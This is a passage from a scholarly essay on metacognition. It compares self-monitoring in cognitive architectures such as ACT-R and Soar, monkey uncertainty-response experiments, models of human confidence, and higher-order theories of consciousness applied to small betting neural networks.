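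The unified and separate designs differ more clearly in how much monitoring interferes with the task. If only one rule can fire at a time, each rule that deals with the state of one's memory delays a rule that deals with the task. A monitor that runs in parallel causes no such delay. Sun and colleagues recount an argument by Reder and Schunn that people must do some monitoring implicitly, because explicit monitoring would use up attention and interfere with the task.

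Metcalfe's procedure could measure how much monitoring interferes with problem solving. One group would rate their warmth at every click, while another would copy a number from a screen, which takes about as much writing. If the first group solved fewer puzzles or took longer, monitoring would seem to compete with problem solving, as the unified design predicts. If the groups did equally well, a parallel monitor would look more likely, although defenders of the unified design could say that the reports arrive automatically and take very little time to read.

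### Reflecting on a procedure

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have looked for signs of explicit reflection in the brain, using problems that force people to rethink a method they have just learned. Wintermute, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Brain Networks Supporting Execution of Mathematical Skills*, taught people to solve "pyramid problems". For example, 9$3 means adding three consecutive numbers, counting down from 9, so 9$3 = 9 + 8 + 7 = 24. People practised 81 such problems on one day. Within the next two days, they worked on exceptions in a brain scanner, such as −2$4, whose answer is −14, and X$4 = 30, where they had to find the starting number.

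Some exceptions are hard even though the usual method works. Solving 208$3 only requires adding 208, 207 and 206, but people were right 64% of the time, and their correct answers took 17.5 seconds. Other exceptions are easier but require a change of method. People solved problems like 5$X = 12 85% of the time, in 9.8 seconds. The researchers could therefore separate a problem's difficulty from the need to revise the procedure.

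Wintermute and colleagues analysed brain scans from 36 people and found two networks of brain areas. The first was active mainly while people worked on a problem, and about equally for ordinary problems and exceptions. The second was much more active for exceptions, especially when people studied the correct solution afterwards. It responded mainly to the need to change the procedure rather than to difficulty, and its activity on exceptions fell with practice. The researchers call it the metacognitive network, but acknowledge that they use the word broadly and that the activity may include processes such as drawing analogies.

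In 2014, Anderson and Jon Fincham reported a larger study of 75 children and adults. They taught everyone a new mathematical procedure and then set problems that required them to change or extend it. They used a statistical method to identify four stages of problem solving from the patterns of brain activity: encoding the problem, planning, solving and responding. Anderson and Fincham then built an ACT-R model that explained how the lengths of these stages varied across 128 problems.

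The model assumes that people can think about the steps of their procedure as facts. An extra metacognitive module can hold, change, create and rehearse these steps. In the pyramid problem X$4 = 30, for example, someone could replace the step "start with the given number" with "start with a guess", and add a step that compares the sum with 30. A guess of 8 gives 26, which is too low, and a guess of 9 gives 30. To make this change, the person needs a version of the procedure that they can state, because one compiled rule in ACT-R cannot read another.

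ACT-R modellers link each module to a part of the brain. *Activity in the fronto-parietal network indicates numerical inductive reasoning beyond calculation* describes how a model can then predict the timing and strength of the scanner signal as well as people's response times and accuracy. Anderson and Fincham linked the metacognitive module to the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain, and their model predicted activity there and in the areas linked to the other modules. This is better evidence than a match with response times alone. But they had used the analysis of the same people's scans to guide how they built the model, so a new set of problems would be a stronger test.

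The differences between children and adults seemed to come from background knowledge and fluency in calculation, not from the ability to modify a procedure. If so, children who do badly on unfamiliar problems may need more arithmetic practice rather than lessons in how to reflect. But that conclusion depends partly on not finding a difference in the ability to modify a procedure, and a larger study might find one.

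The metacognitive module does not fit neatly into either design, because it is separate from the rest of ACT-R but revises procedures rather than monitoring the other modules. Laird and colleagues would have the system hold the steps in its ordinary working memory, so they would need another explanation for the prefrontal activity. They could argue that the area is involved in revising any complicated plan. Researchers could test this by asking people to correct a faulty procedure that someone else had written. If the area were just as active as when people revised their own procedures, it would seem to deal with procedures in general.

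### What such systems record

Most designers use a separate level to monitor the system's thinking. Nolte and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on architectures that record their own thinking and use that record to improve their performance. The review's companion website, Metacognition Lab's *Systematic Review on Metacognitive Tracing*, counts 36 systems, though other counts in the review are 35 and 37. About 54% of these systems have one level that monitors another, and nearly a fifth have a single level that monitors itself. These figures are approximate because few designers say which arrangement they use and one of the reviewers classified the systems alone.

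The records differ greatly in content and detail. Soar can store the contents of its working memory on every cycle. Metacat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters, keeps only the events it rates as important, such as an idea that failed. It uses them to avoid trying the same wrong idea again. CARINA, which its designers have used to tutor students, records how long its processes normally take so that it can detect unusually slow ones. Some systems also store emotions or levels of confidence.

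Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding system, records causes as well as events. In one example, a driver runs out of petrol. The record links this event to an inference, and the inference to the conclusion that the driver should have filled up when the tank was low. If the system fails to understand a story, it compares the record with stored patterns of failure. A matching pattern indicates the probable cause and a way to learn what was missing.

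About 56% of the systems record their thinking only as symbols. Another 22% attach numbers to those symbols, and just one uses numbers alone. This is unsurprising, because these systems have to reason about their records, and a rule can respond to "the retrieval failed" more easily than to a pattern of network weights.

It is much harder to say which kind of record is best. The reviewers found a quantitative test comparing performance with and without the record for only about 17% of the systems. Most of these tests favoured using the record. In one, a tutoring program based on CARINA recommended an available resource 98% of the time with its record and 71% without it. In ACT-R, however, learning from recorded episodes generally worsened performance on a problem-solving task, and helped only when the problems were randomised or smaller.

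For some systems, even this kind of test would reveal little. SCADS models how four- and five-year-olds discover better ways to add. It occasionally rearranges the steps of a method and uses its record to check whether the new version is more efficient. Without the record it would probably not learn at all, which would show that SCADS needs the record but not that the record is better than some other way of learning. SCADS reproduces several things children do, such as finding simpler methods more often, but this is evidence for the whole model and does not isolate the record's contribution.

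Nolte and colleagues found no test that compared any two of the systems. Most of the systems had performed only simple tasks, such as caring for plants on a board of 100 squares, and many reports left out details needed to rebuild the system. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, reviews more recent attempts to build self-monitoring AI and discusses human abilities that researchers have not yet explored thoroughly.

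Nolte and colleagues recommend shared tests of skills such as self-correction, perhaps as part of RoboCup, an international robotics competition. These tests would show which designs are most useful, but to find out which is most like a person, researchers would have to compare several of them with the same human data. Metcalfe's ratings would be a good start, because a successful model would have to be less confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

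## What a match with human behaviour shows about mechanism

Comparing several architectures with the same human data would eliminate those that fit badly, but more than one might fit well. In the sugar factory task, for example, models built in ACT-R and CLARION both did about as well as people. John Anderson argued in 1978 that a theorist can almost always construct a different model that fits the same data equally well.

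### Two models that give the same answers

Suppose someone learns from four berries that those 4 and 6 millimetres wide are safe and those 12 and 14 millimetres wide are poisonous. One model of this person stores the rule that any berry wider than 9 millimetres is poisonous. Another model stores the four berries and gives each new berry the label of the one closest to it in size. Because 9 is halfway between 6 and 12, the two models agree about every berry except one of exactly 9 millimetres. Testing the person on more berries of other sizes would therefore not show which model is right.

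Now the person learns that a 20-millimetre berry is safe. The similarity model will call an 18-millimetre berry safe, because 18 is closer to 20 than to 14, while the rule model will still call it poisonous, so testing the person on that berry would tell the models apart. But a defender of the rule model could change how it forms rules, so that it puts a boundary halfway between any two neighbouring berries with different labels. The boundaries would then be at 9 and 17, and the models would again give the same answers, even though they still store different things.

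Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, made this point in general form. Psychologists were arguing about whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. Anderson divided any such theory into a way of encoding a stimulus (E), a way of transforming the resulting representation (T) and a way of turning a representation into a response (D). Suppose that f translates every representation in the first theory into one in the second, and that f⁻¹ translates it back. The second theory can then use these processes, where S is a stimulus and J is one of its own representations:

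E*(S) = f(E(S))

T*(J) = f(T(f⁻¹(J)))

D*(J) = D(f⁻¹(J))

The second line means translating the representation back, transforming it as in the first theory, and translating the result. Each step in one theory then has a counterpart in the other, so the two give the same responses. They also take the same time if corresponding steps do. Because the second theory also requires translation, Anderson has to assume that its processes can run faster. He remarks that only better knowledge of the brain could rule this out.

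In practice the second theory may not need the detour. Anderson's example is an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. A picture model could represent the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotate the grid a little at a time until the letter was upright, and compare it with a stored grid. A model based on statements could list the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles, and at each step change only the numbers that give the letter's orientation. Both models take longer when the letter is further from upright. Anderson considers changing a number gradually no more arbitrary than rotating a picture gradually.

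The proof requires the translation to preserve all distinctions. The berry rule does not, because berries of 5, 6, 12 and 13 millimetres would have produced the same boundary of 9. A model that stores only the boundary can't tell whether the person has seen a 4-millimetre berry before. Asking people which berries they recognise would therefore distinguish the models, unless the rule model's defender added a memory for individual berries. Asking people in the sugar factory task to pick out a relevant past trial would be a useful test for the same reason.

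### Replies to the argument

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accused Anderson of five fallacies. One was assuming that the states of rival theories can be reversibly translated into each other. Another was concluding that models based on statements deserve as much credence as image models because both can account for the same data. Hayes-Roth maintained that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively. Anderson answered him and another critic, Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

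Anderson had anticipated part of the second complaint, that a theory seems to deserve credit when it predicts a result its rival has to change to accommodate. He agreed that a successful prediction is evidence for a representation together with the processes that use it. But the same representation with other processes would have predicted something else, so the prediction isn't evidence for the representation alone. This seems right, and it still allows evidence for whole models.

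In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller distinguishes two ways in which programs can be equivalent. His example is a computer that turns the inputs 1 to 6 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might calculate (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, or it might add 2n − n at the end instead of n. The two programs are weakly equivalent because they always give the same answers, but they are not strongly equivalent because they pass through different states on the way.

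Anderson's imitation is strongly equivalent to the original by Buller's definition, because their states correspond one to one and in the same order. Anderson sympathises with people who feel that the distinction between two such models is almost meaningless. His proof therefore casts more doubt on claims about format, such as whether intuition consists of rules or network weights, than on claims about steps. For monitoring, the steps matter more than the format, because if a person chooses an answer and then evaluates that choice, a model without the second step is wrong about her in any format.

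Anderson thought modelling was worthwhile despite his proof. Most models will not fit the data at all, and disproving one model also disproves every model equivalent to it.

### When a good fit counts

A model can also fit because its builder could have adjusted it to fit almost anything. Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit means little until readers know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether those results were plausible in the first place.

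In ACT-R's model of the two-button experiment, the 86% preference for the more likely button depends on a ratio that the modellers fitted to the data, the value of the goal divided by the noise. A ratio of about 0.5 would have matched a preference of 60%, and a ratio of about 3.7 would have matched 95%. The final percentage alone therefore barely tests the model, which would have failed only if people had come to prefer the less likely button, which nobody expected.

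*Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes an exemplar model that made a falsifiable prediction, which turned out to be wrong. According to exemplar theory, an animal learns a category by storing its members separately and comparing each new item with all of them. Even a perfectly typical item can't be close to every stored member, so the animal should sometimes reject it. But a macaque accepted the most typical items as often as possible. Even with its best settings, the model's predictions were off by about 10% for each type of item.

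Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory that had led to progress after winning support mainly through good fits. Rodgers and Rowe offered six examples, including Kepler's work. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* argued that Kepler's theory and the two other examples from outside psychology had clearly ruled out plausible results, as Roberts and Pashler recommend, and that the three psychological examples were flawed. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, develops the same requirement that a theory should survive a test it might plausibly have failed.

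Anderson and Christian Lebiere respond by making one architecture, with fixed timing, account for many tasks. A modeller can choose a value freely to fit one experiment, but has much less freedom if the same value must also work in the next twenty. Because each rule firing takes 50 milliseconds, a model that needs 16 firings to multiply 17 by 16 can't answer in under 0.8 seconds, whatever its other settings. Fixed timing also makes imitation harder, since Anderson's proof allowed the rival theory to run at any speed.

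Anderson and Lebiere take the demand for breadth from Allen Newell, who helped create Soar. Newell complained that theories of short-term memory fitted laboratory results without showing that a person with such a memory could function intelligently. Anderson and Lebiere add that a theory is wrong if it correctly predicts how people recall a list but implies that they can't follow a story. They graded ACT-R against twelve broad requirements, giving it their highest mark for working at human speed and their lowest for its relation to evolution.

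Modellers have a good answer to the charge of unlimited flexibility when they keep parts of a model fixed across tasks, but they still write new rules for each task and often adjust the retrieval threshold or the scale of retrieval times. The most persuasive fits are those where they change nothing, as when Lebiere and others applied their model of intelligence analysis to a second group of people.

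### Monkeys that decline hard trials

Research on animals' uncertainty shows how hard it is to draw conclusions about monitoring from a model's fit to behaviour. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, a macaque saw a box of lit pixels at one of 60 density levels. The correct response was "sparse" for levels 1 to 30 and "dense" for levels 31 to 60. A correct answer earned food, and a wrong one paused the game. A third response let the macaque skip to the next trial without reward or penalty.

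Over about 3,000 trials, the macaque declined mostly near the boundary between levels 30 and 31, where errors were most likely. People often show the same pattern and say they declined because they felt uncertain. The macaque might have been monitoring its uncertainty too.

The animal might also have learned which responses were rewarded. Suppose food is worth 1, a pause is worth −2 and declining is worth 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average value is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. An animal that had learned these averages for each density would answer easy trials and decline hard ones without estimating anything about its own mind.

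Smith and colleagues built an associative model and a metacognitive model, each with two adjustable settings. In the associative model, answering becomes less attractive towards the middle densities, where errors are common, while the attraction of declining stays constant. The animal makes whichever response is more attractive. In the metacognitive model, the animal sets two boundaries and declines any trial that seems to fall between them. The best boundaries were at levels 27.1 and 34.2. Both models include perceptual error, so a box at level 10 might look like anything from 8 to 12.

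The associative model's predictions differed from the macaque's response rates by an average of 1.9 percentage points, and the metacognitive model's by 1.4. When Smith and colleagues fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, the average difference was only 0.13 points. The two models match so closely because, in the associative model, there is a density on each side of the middle at which declining becomes more attractive than answering, and those two points act as the metacognitive model's two boundaries.

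The models are not quite equivalent, although Smith and colleagues call them "exactly the same mathematical thing". If they were, their best fits would be equally good, but the metacognitive model's summed squared error was 37.5% lower. To show equivalence, Smith and colleagues used 17 simulated animals that all had boundaries at equal distances from the middle, but the metacognitive model also allows unequal distances. This extra freedom isn't evidence of metacognition, because an animal might also find one kind of error more unpleasant than the other.

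Smith and colleagues complain that many researchers take a successful associative model as proof that an animal was not monitoring itself. They compare this to inferring rain from an umbrella, which someone might be carrying for shade. Smith led some of the disputed experiments and favours a metacognitive interpretation, but he and his co-authors accept that the same objection applies to the metacognitive model.

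### Tests designed to separate the explanations

Experimenters have tried to remove the cues and rewards that associative learning could use. They stopped rewarding animals for declining trials, and replaced tests of visible features such as density with tests of memory, so that the animals could not just learn to avoid unpleasant-looking stimuli. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman, Coutinho, Beran and Smith went further by withholding feedback until humans and monkeys had completed a whole block of trials, then giving it as a rearranged summary. Both species still declined the hardest trials. The researchers suggested that the monkeys might be monitoring their own decisions, though not necessarily with full self-awareness.

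They also argued that the result ruled out low-level associative learning. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple reinforcement learning model could account for their key findings, and for several others that researchers had thought such models couldn't explain. This refutes the claim that only metacognition could explain the results, but it doesn't show that the monkeys learned the way the model does.

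An animal may also decline merely because neither answer strongly attracts it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews two ways of testing this. One lets the animal decline, or bet on its success, before the test begins or after it has answered, when declining no longer competes with the answers. Apes and macaques have judged their chances accurately under these conditions.

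Another test varies the reward in a task where food is hidden in one of several tubes and the animal can look inside before choosing. If animals look only because no tube attracts them, a better reward should make them choose sooner and look less. Neither apes nor macaques did. When looking took more effort, great apes looked much less if they had seen where the food went, but still looked often if they had not. A fixed habit of searching for food would not produce that difference.

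Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain these results, but an earlier review by Robert Hampton of Emory University concluded that associative learning or other mechanisms without introspection could explain many of the demonstrations. Each control excludes one explanation, so a critic can still propose a different cue for each experiment. Subias and colleagues suggest making animals switch between several tasks in one session. If an animal declined the hard trials of an unfamiliar task from the start, it could not have learned to do so from that task's rewards.

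Finding an external cue would not settle the matter either. Subias and colleagues point out that people may also use such cues in metacognitive judgements. In Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiments, for example, people judged whether they knew an answer partly by how familiar the numbers looked.

### One stage or two in human confidence

Models of human confidence raise a similar problem. Suppose someone judges whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Her evidence is a normally distributed number, x, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 when the dots drift right and −1 when they drift left. She answers "right" if x is above zero. If both directions are equally common, the probability that the dots are drifting right, given x, is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

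In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same evidence as the choice. If the evidence x is 0.2, she answers "right" with 60% confidence, and if x is 1.5, she is 95% confident. In a second-order model, a later stage evaluates the choice using a separate or noisier reading. If she answered "right" on an x of 0.2 and the second reading is −0.8, her answer has only a 17% chance of being correct based on that second reading, so she now thinks she made a mistake.

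The first-order model can't produce this result, because evidence that favoured "left" would have made her answer "left". Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw made such cases central to their 2017 comparison of confidence models, *Self-evaluation of decision-making*. But evidence may keep arriving after someone has answered, and then a single stream of evidence, read once for the choice and again for confidence, would also let her notice the error.

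People's confidence often distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones less well than the evidence behind the choice would allow. Noise in a second stage would explain this, but so would a single stage in which the boundary for "very confident" varies from trial to trial. Suppose the evidence is x, the boundary is 1 and the noise on a given trial is e. The second-stage model reports high confidence in the answer "right" when x + e > 1. The single-stage model does so when x > 1 − e, which is the same condition. Ratings alone therefore can't distinguish these two models, just as response rates couldn't distinguish the two models of the macaque.

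Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau compared models on a more unusual pattern of results in *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness* (2016). They briefly displayed a figure and then a second shape around its position, which makes the figure harder to see. Changing the delay between the two changed how visible people said the figure was, while their accuracy at identifying it stayed about the same. One group of models used the same information for identification and visibility ratings, a second used two independent channels, and a third had a late stage that evaluated the quality of earlier processing.

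The models with a late stage did best after allowing for complexity. This is reasonable evidence that the ratings involved more than the information behind the choice. Still, visibility is not quite the same as confidence, and the comparison ranked only the models that Maniscalco and Lau had built.

Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev later compared 14 models using three large experiments, in *How do humans give confidence?* (2024). In two experiments, the best model added noise to confidence but not to the choice. In the third, the best model based confidence on the evidence for the chosen answer and ignored the evidence against it. A new model that combined two of the more consistent performers then did better than both of them in all three experiments. Shekhar and Rahnev also generated artificial data from each model to test whether their method could identify which model had produced it.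 It usually could, but some models were hard to tell apart.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

Predictions made in advance can separate models that fit existing data equally well. For example, an experimenter could remind people in writing before every trial what each confidence rating means. If confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because the boundaries between ratings shift from trial to trial, the reminder should make confidence more accurate, but if the cause is noise in a second stage, the reminder should make little difference. Fixing all the other settings beforehand would prevent the modeller from adjusting them afterwards to make the failed explanation fit.

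Response times can reveal mental steps that the answers alone do not. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people between one and six digits and two seconds later asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. People took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position made no difference. They therefore seemed to check the whole list even after finding the digit, which few theorists would have guessed because it is wasteful. Yet Anderson cites work by James Townsend on how hard it is to distinguish such a serial search from a parallel one. A parallel search would also slow down with longer lists if the comparisons shared a limited capacity.

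Buller argues that response times can support one program over another only if each kind of step in the program corresponds to a particular kind of brain process. Otherwise there is no reason to expect a given step to take the same time on different occasions, so the number of steps cannot predict the response time. ACT-R makes this sort of assumption when it fixes the time for a step at 50 milliseconds, so the evidence from its response times depends partly on a claim about the brain.

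Anderson thought that direct observation of the brain could settle the dispute about imagery. If someone found a grid on the brain's surface whose active points formed a picture of the object, it would be unreasonable to deny that the brain stored a picture. But nobody had found anything like that, and he thought inferences from indirect brain measures were riskier than inferences from behaviour. His later imaging work with Jon Fincham was also indirect, though it provided additional measurements that could have contradicted their model.

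Selective impairment is especially useful for studying monitoring. Subias and colleagues discuss several studies of monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain. The animals' judgements about their performance no longer matched their memory or perception, and they behaved as if they did not know things they did know. One of these studies, *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022), concerns the role of prefrontal cortex in linking confidence to performance.

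If impaired monkeys merely declined or bet more often, the result would not separate the associative model from the metacognitive one, because both could represent it by moving a threshold. The result would be more informative if the monkeys' confidence followed their accuracy less closely while the accuracy itself stayed the same. The simplest first-order model can't reproduce that result, because any damage to the evidence would also affect the choice. It would need an added source of noise that affects only confidence, and it would then have a separate part for the damage to affect.

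## Whether a system that monitors itself is aware of its own states

ACT-R's developers have been modest about how well it explains self-awareness. In 2003, Anderson and Lebiere graded it against twelve requirements, one of which was to account for phenomena that reflect consciousness and explain how they are useful to a person. They graded ACT-R "Worse" on this requirement, meaning that it had done less well than on most of the others. It had models of implicit memory but no analysis of subliminal perception or metacognition.

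Anderson and Lebiere thought ACT-R implied that people are potentially conscious of whatever their buffers contain: the current goal, the fact they have just recalled, the object they are attending to, and what their hands are doing. They expected the architecture to need further buffers for states such as pain and hunger. In their view, ACT-R is aware of a buffer's contents only as its rules use them, with no inner observer watching the buffers.

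Taatgen takes much the same position, with two complications. People are probably aware of more than the single object that fits in the visual buffer. They may also have a feeling of knowing while a retrieval is still running or has only partly succeeded. The buffer account has trouble explaining that feeling, because the fact they are looking for has not yet reached a buffer.

The account is a reasonable theory of what people can report. It fits Block's concept of access, since any rule can use a chunk in a buffer for reasoning or speech. But being aware of a fact is different from being aware that one remembers it. When the retrieval buffer holds "The lawyer is in the store", the chunk represents the lawyer and the store but not the system as remembering. Anderson and Lebiere left activations implicit because activation controls access to explicit knowledge. If activation had to be explicit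 too, something else would have to control access to it, and so on without end.

### What higher-order theories require

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the person represents herself as being in it. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, this representation is a thought. Cleeremans (2014), in *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, uses the example of a printed letter J. A person's brain may represent the letter, but she sees it consciously only if she also has a thought that she is seeing it. The thought must not be inferred, so if she concludes from her clenched fists that she is angry, the conclusion does not make her anger conscious. The higher-order thought need not be conscious itself. For that, she would need a further thought about it.

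Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner describe the steps by which a mind comes to represent its own states. It can represent a property (yellow), then a thing that has it (the flower is yellow), then the fact that this is so, and finally its own attitude to the fact (I know that the flower is yellow). ACT-R's chunks can easily represent the first three, but only the last is about the system's own state.

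A system can represent a representation without being aware of its own states. Nolte and colleagues point out that an apple icon represents an apple, so someone who thinks about the icon is representing a representation, but she is not thinking about her own mind.

Hakwan Lau's version centers on a monitor and does not require a thought. Michel and Lau's *Higher-order theories do just fine* sets out three things the monitor must do: distinguish sensory activity that comes from the outside world from activity the brain has generated itself, distinguish meaningful signals from noise, and send the result to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. Suppose someone waiting for a call thinks she feels her phone buzz. The buzz might be real, imagined, or a random twitch. If the monitor classified it as real, she would believe that someone is calling.

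Many researchers reject both Rosenthal's and Lau's higher-order theories. The main rival is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough to influence processing everywhere. ACT-R's buffer account is closer to this theory than to Rosenthal's or Lau's, so if ACT-R failed a higher-order test, that would show only that the account does not cover awareness of one's own states, not that ACT-R's builders are wrong about consciousness.

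### How ACT-R compares

ACT-R's existing buffers do not meet Rosenthal's condition, because their contents are about things like lawyers, numbers and keys rather than the system's own states. Activation does depend on the state of the system's memory, but it is a number rather than a thought, and no rule can read it. A modeller could write a rule that detects a fast retrieval and puts "confidence: high" in the goal buffer. That chunk might count as being about the system's own memory, but the system would have inferred it from its own behaviour, as a person might infer that she is angry from her clenched fists.

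The process-state buffers that Laird and colleagues propose for the Common Model come closer to making a system aware of its own states. A report that the answer is probably in memory is about the system's own state, and the system doesn't need a rule to infer it. It is less clear that such a report is a thought. A car's oil light also indicates the car's own state, but we don't think the car has a concept of oil. A system would show some sign of having a concept of memory if it could also apply that concept elsewhere, for example to conclude that another player probably remembers a word.

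| | Rosenthal: a thought that one is in the state | Lau: a monitor of perception that informs belief |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the existing buffers | no, they are about the task | no, they are what a monitor would have to check |
| Confidence from activation | no, it is a number or an inference | partly: it tracks the reliability of memory, not perception |
| Proposed process-state buffers | perhaps, if the system has a concept of memory | partly: rules can use the reports, but nothing yet tells perception from imagination |

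The judgment in the last cell holds even though the proposal also includes a way to mark imagined situations. That mark records information the system already has, namely that it has started to imagine a chess move, whereas Lau's monitor has to infer where an unmarked signal came from.

### Networks that bet on their own answers

The best-known attempt to build a higher-order mechanism uses neural networks instead of rules. *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) simulated three experiments in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked people to bet on their own decisions. The idea is that people who know they are right will bet high, and that people who answer well but bet badly are using knowledge they don't know they have.

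One experiment tested GY, a patient with blindsight, who can sometimes locate things in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. When the stimuli were faint, he chose the right location 74% of the time but placed a high bet on only 18% of trials. In another experiment, people memorised strings of letters such as TSXVPP, which followed hidden rules, and then judged whether new strings followed the same rules.

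In these two experiments, each model consists of two connected networks. The first is trained to reproduce its input, and its output serves as its answer. The second receives the unit-by-unit difference between that input and output, places a high or low bet, and learns to bet high when the first network is right. Its bets therefore depend on the first network's error, not simply on the strength of the stimulus.

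For the letter strings, Pasquali and colleagues trained the second network on random patterns, reset the first network, and then gave the first network the strings to learn. The second network could still bet usefully on material it had never seen. Similarly, people can judge their confidence in a new task without relearning how to do so.

Pasquali and colleagues report a good fit to the human data. With faint stimuli, the networks located 78.5% correctly, but only 48.5% of their bets were good (high when right or low when wrong), which Pasquali and colleagues describe as chance. However, that percentage depends heavily on how often a network bets high. Comparing the bets that follow right answers with those that follow wrong ones is more informative, and the reported figures allow this.

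| Share of answers followed by a high bet | People: right | People: wrong | Networks: right | Networks: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 16% | 23% | 37% | 9% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Letter strings, rules not explained | 45% | 33% | 51% | 30% |
| Letter strings, rules explained | 73% | 27% | 65% | 25% |

GY's bets on faint stimuli had little to do with whether he was right. The networks were cautious, but they bet high four times as often after a right answer as after a wrong one. They could still tell good answers from bad ones, so they did not reproduce the most striking feature of blindsight. The networks matched people more closely on the letter strings, although the networks that stood in for people who knew the rules judged 98% of the strings correctly, against 73% for the people. Pasquali and colleagues could not explain the rules to these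 networks, so they gave them more training instead.

The third experiment was a gambling task in which people chose cards from four decks and bet on each card before turning it over. They learned to choose good decks well before they learned to bet well, unless the experimenters kept asking about their strategy. In the simulation, the second network reads the first network's internal units, and Pasquali and colleagues represent the questions by raising the second network's learning rate. The simulated learning curves look like the human ones, but a higher learning rate will make almost any network catch up sooner. Pasquali and colleagues also concede that betting is a poor measure of awareness here, because people see the result of every bet and could learn to bet well without being aware of what they know.

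Cleeremans describes a simpler network that shows the same problem. The first part learns to identify the digits 0 to 9, and the second bets on its answers. At first, the first part is right about one time in ten, so a second part that always bets low will make a good bet about 90% of the time without any information about the particular answer. By the 40th round of training, the first part identifies digits well above chance, but the bets have fallen to chance. Cleeremans compares this stage to a person who answers correctly while claiming to guess. Later the answers and the bets improve together, which he interprets as a shift from unconscious to conscious processing.

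### Whether symbols can be unconscious

Cleeremans prefers neural networks partly because he thinks purely symbolic theories cannot explain unconscious knowledge. In such theories, a fact or rule has no effect on behaviour until a processor accesses it, and being aware of knowledge also involves accessing it. He concludes that any symbolic knowledge that affects behaviour must be conscious, whereas the weights of a network affect behaviour without anything accessing them.

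The conclusion doesn't follow from those premises. Even if awareness requires access, a system could have access without awareness. ACT-R, for example, has to access a rule to select it, but the rule never enters a buffer, so on the buffer account the system is not aware of it. Cleeremans accepts that ACT-R and CLARION have taken on many features of neural networks, and activation is one of them. His argument is stronger against older theories in which all knowledge was symbolic and a single processor had the same access to everything.

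Cleeremans has a better argument about practice. If unconscious knowledge consists of compiled rules, which ACT-R can build from facts that were once explicit, then everything we know unconsciously must once have been conscious. But he cites evidence that people are sensitive to regularities in spelling that nobody ever made explicit to them. A defender of ACT-R could answer this objection without giving up symbols by arguing that a reader was aware of each word, which left a chunk in memory, but never of the pattern the chunks share. When she retrieves several similar words at once to judge a new spelling, the pattern would affect her judgement even though no chunk encodes it.

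### The small network problem

Borrowing a phrase from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, Cleeremans says that when a network learns something, the knowledge is "in" the network but not yet "for" it. A second network is supposed to change that by representing what the first one knows. Cleeremans claims that any system that has learned about its own representations has conscious experience, and that no other system does.

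His digit network has learned about its own representations, so by his claim it should have conscious experience. Yet he and his co-authors had written in 2010 that it was "obvious" that none of their networks was conscious. The two statements conflict unless "learned about its own representations" means more than the digit network does. Either monitoring one's own answers and betting on them is not sufficient for higher-order awareness, or we have to accept that a simple network of 219 units is aware of its own states.

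In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) claimed that, for each theory of consciousness they considered, some tiny network meets its conditions. Two neurons that excite each other are enough for a theory based on feedback, and a thermostat is enough for one based on a loop between perception and action. Adding neurons does not by itself solve the problem, since a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, seems no more likely to be conscious than a row of three.

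They extended the argument to higher-order theories in a single sentence, without describing a network, but the betting networks can serve as an example. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) later made the argument directly against higher-order theories in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*. As Michel and Lau summarise the challenge, theorists who use "thought" in the everyday sense can't easily say which animals or machines have higher-order thoughts, while those who use it for any two-stage computation have to accept that very small networks are conscious.

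Michel and Lau reject both options. They say that Rosenthal's theory requires the higher-order state to be able to represent concepts, and they doubt that small networks have any. This seems right about the betting networks. A high bet could mean "I am right", "this is an easy one" or just "press the left key", and nothing else in the network depends on which it is. On Lau's theory, the monitor has three tasks, and a betting network performs only part of one, distinguishing a signal from noise. It has no imagination that it would need to tell apart from perception, and no general reasoning that its verdict could affect.

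These replies defend the theories against the counterexample of small networks, but they also confirm that accurate betting is not sufficient for awareness. They make awareness depend mostly on concepts and general reasoning, which symbolic architectures handle comparatively well. ACT-R already has structured facts, goals and rules that combine them. If it also had process-state buffers and a working monitor of perception, Michel and Lau's objections to small networks would not apply to it.

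They accept that a machine with the right monitor would be conscious in principle. But they add that the machine might have to be so brain-like that it would be essentially biological, because only certain materials may be able to do the job in real time. That is possible, though they give no specific reason to think the monitor needs special hardware. They also wrote that no AI system had such a monitor, referring to the systems of around 2020.

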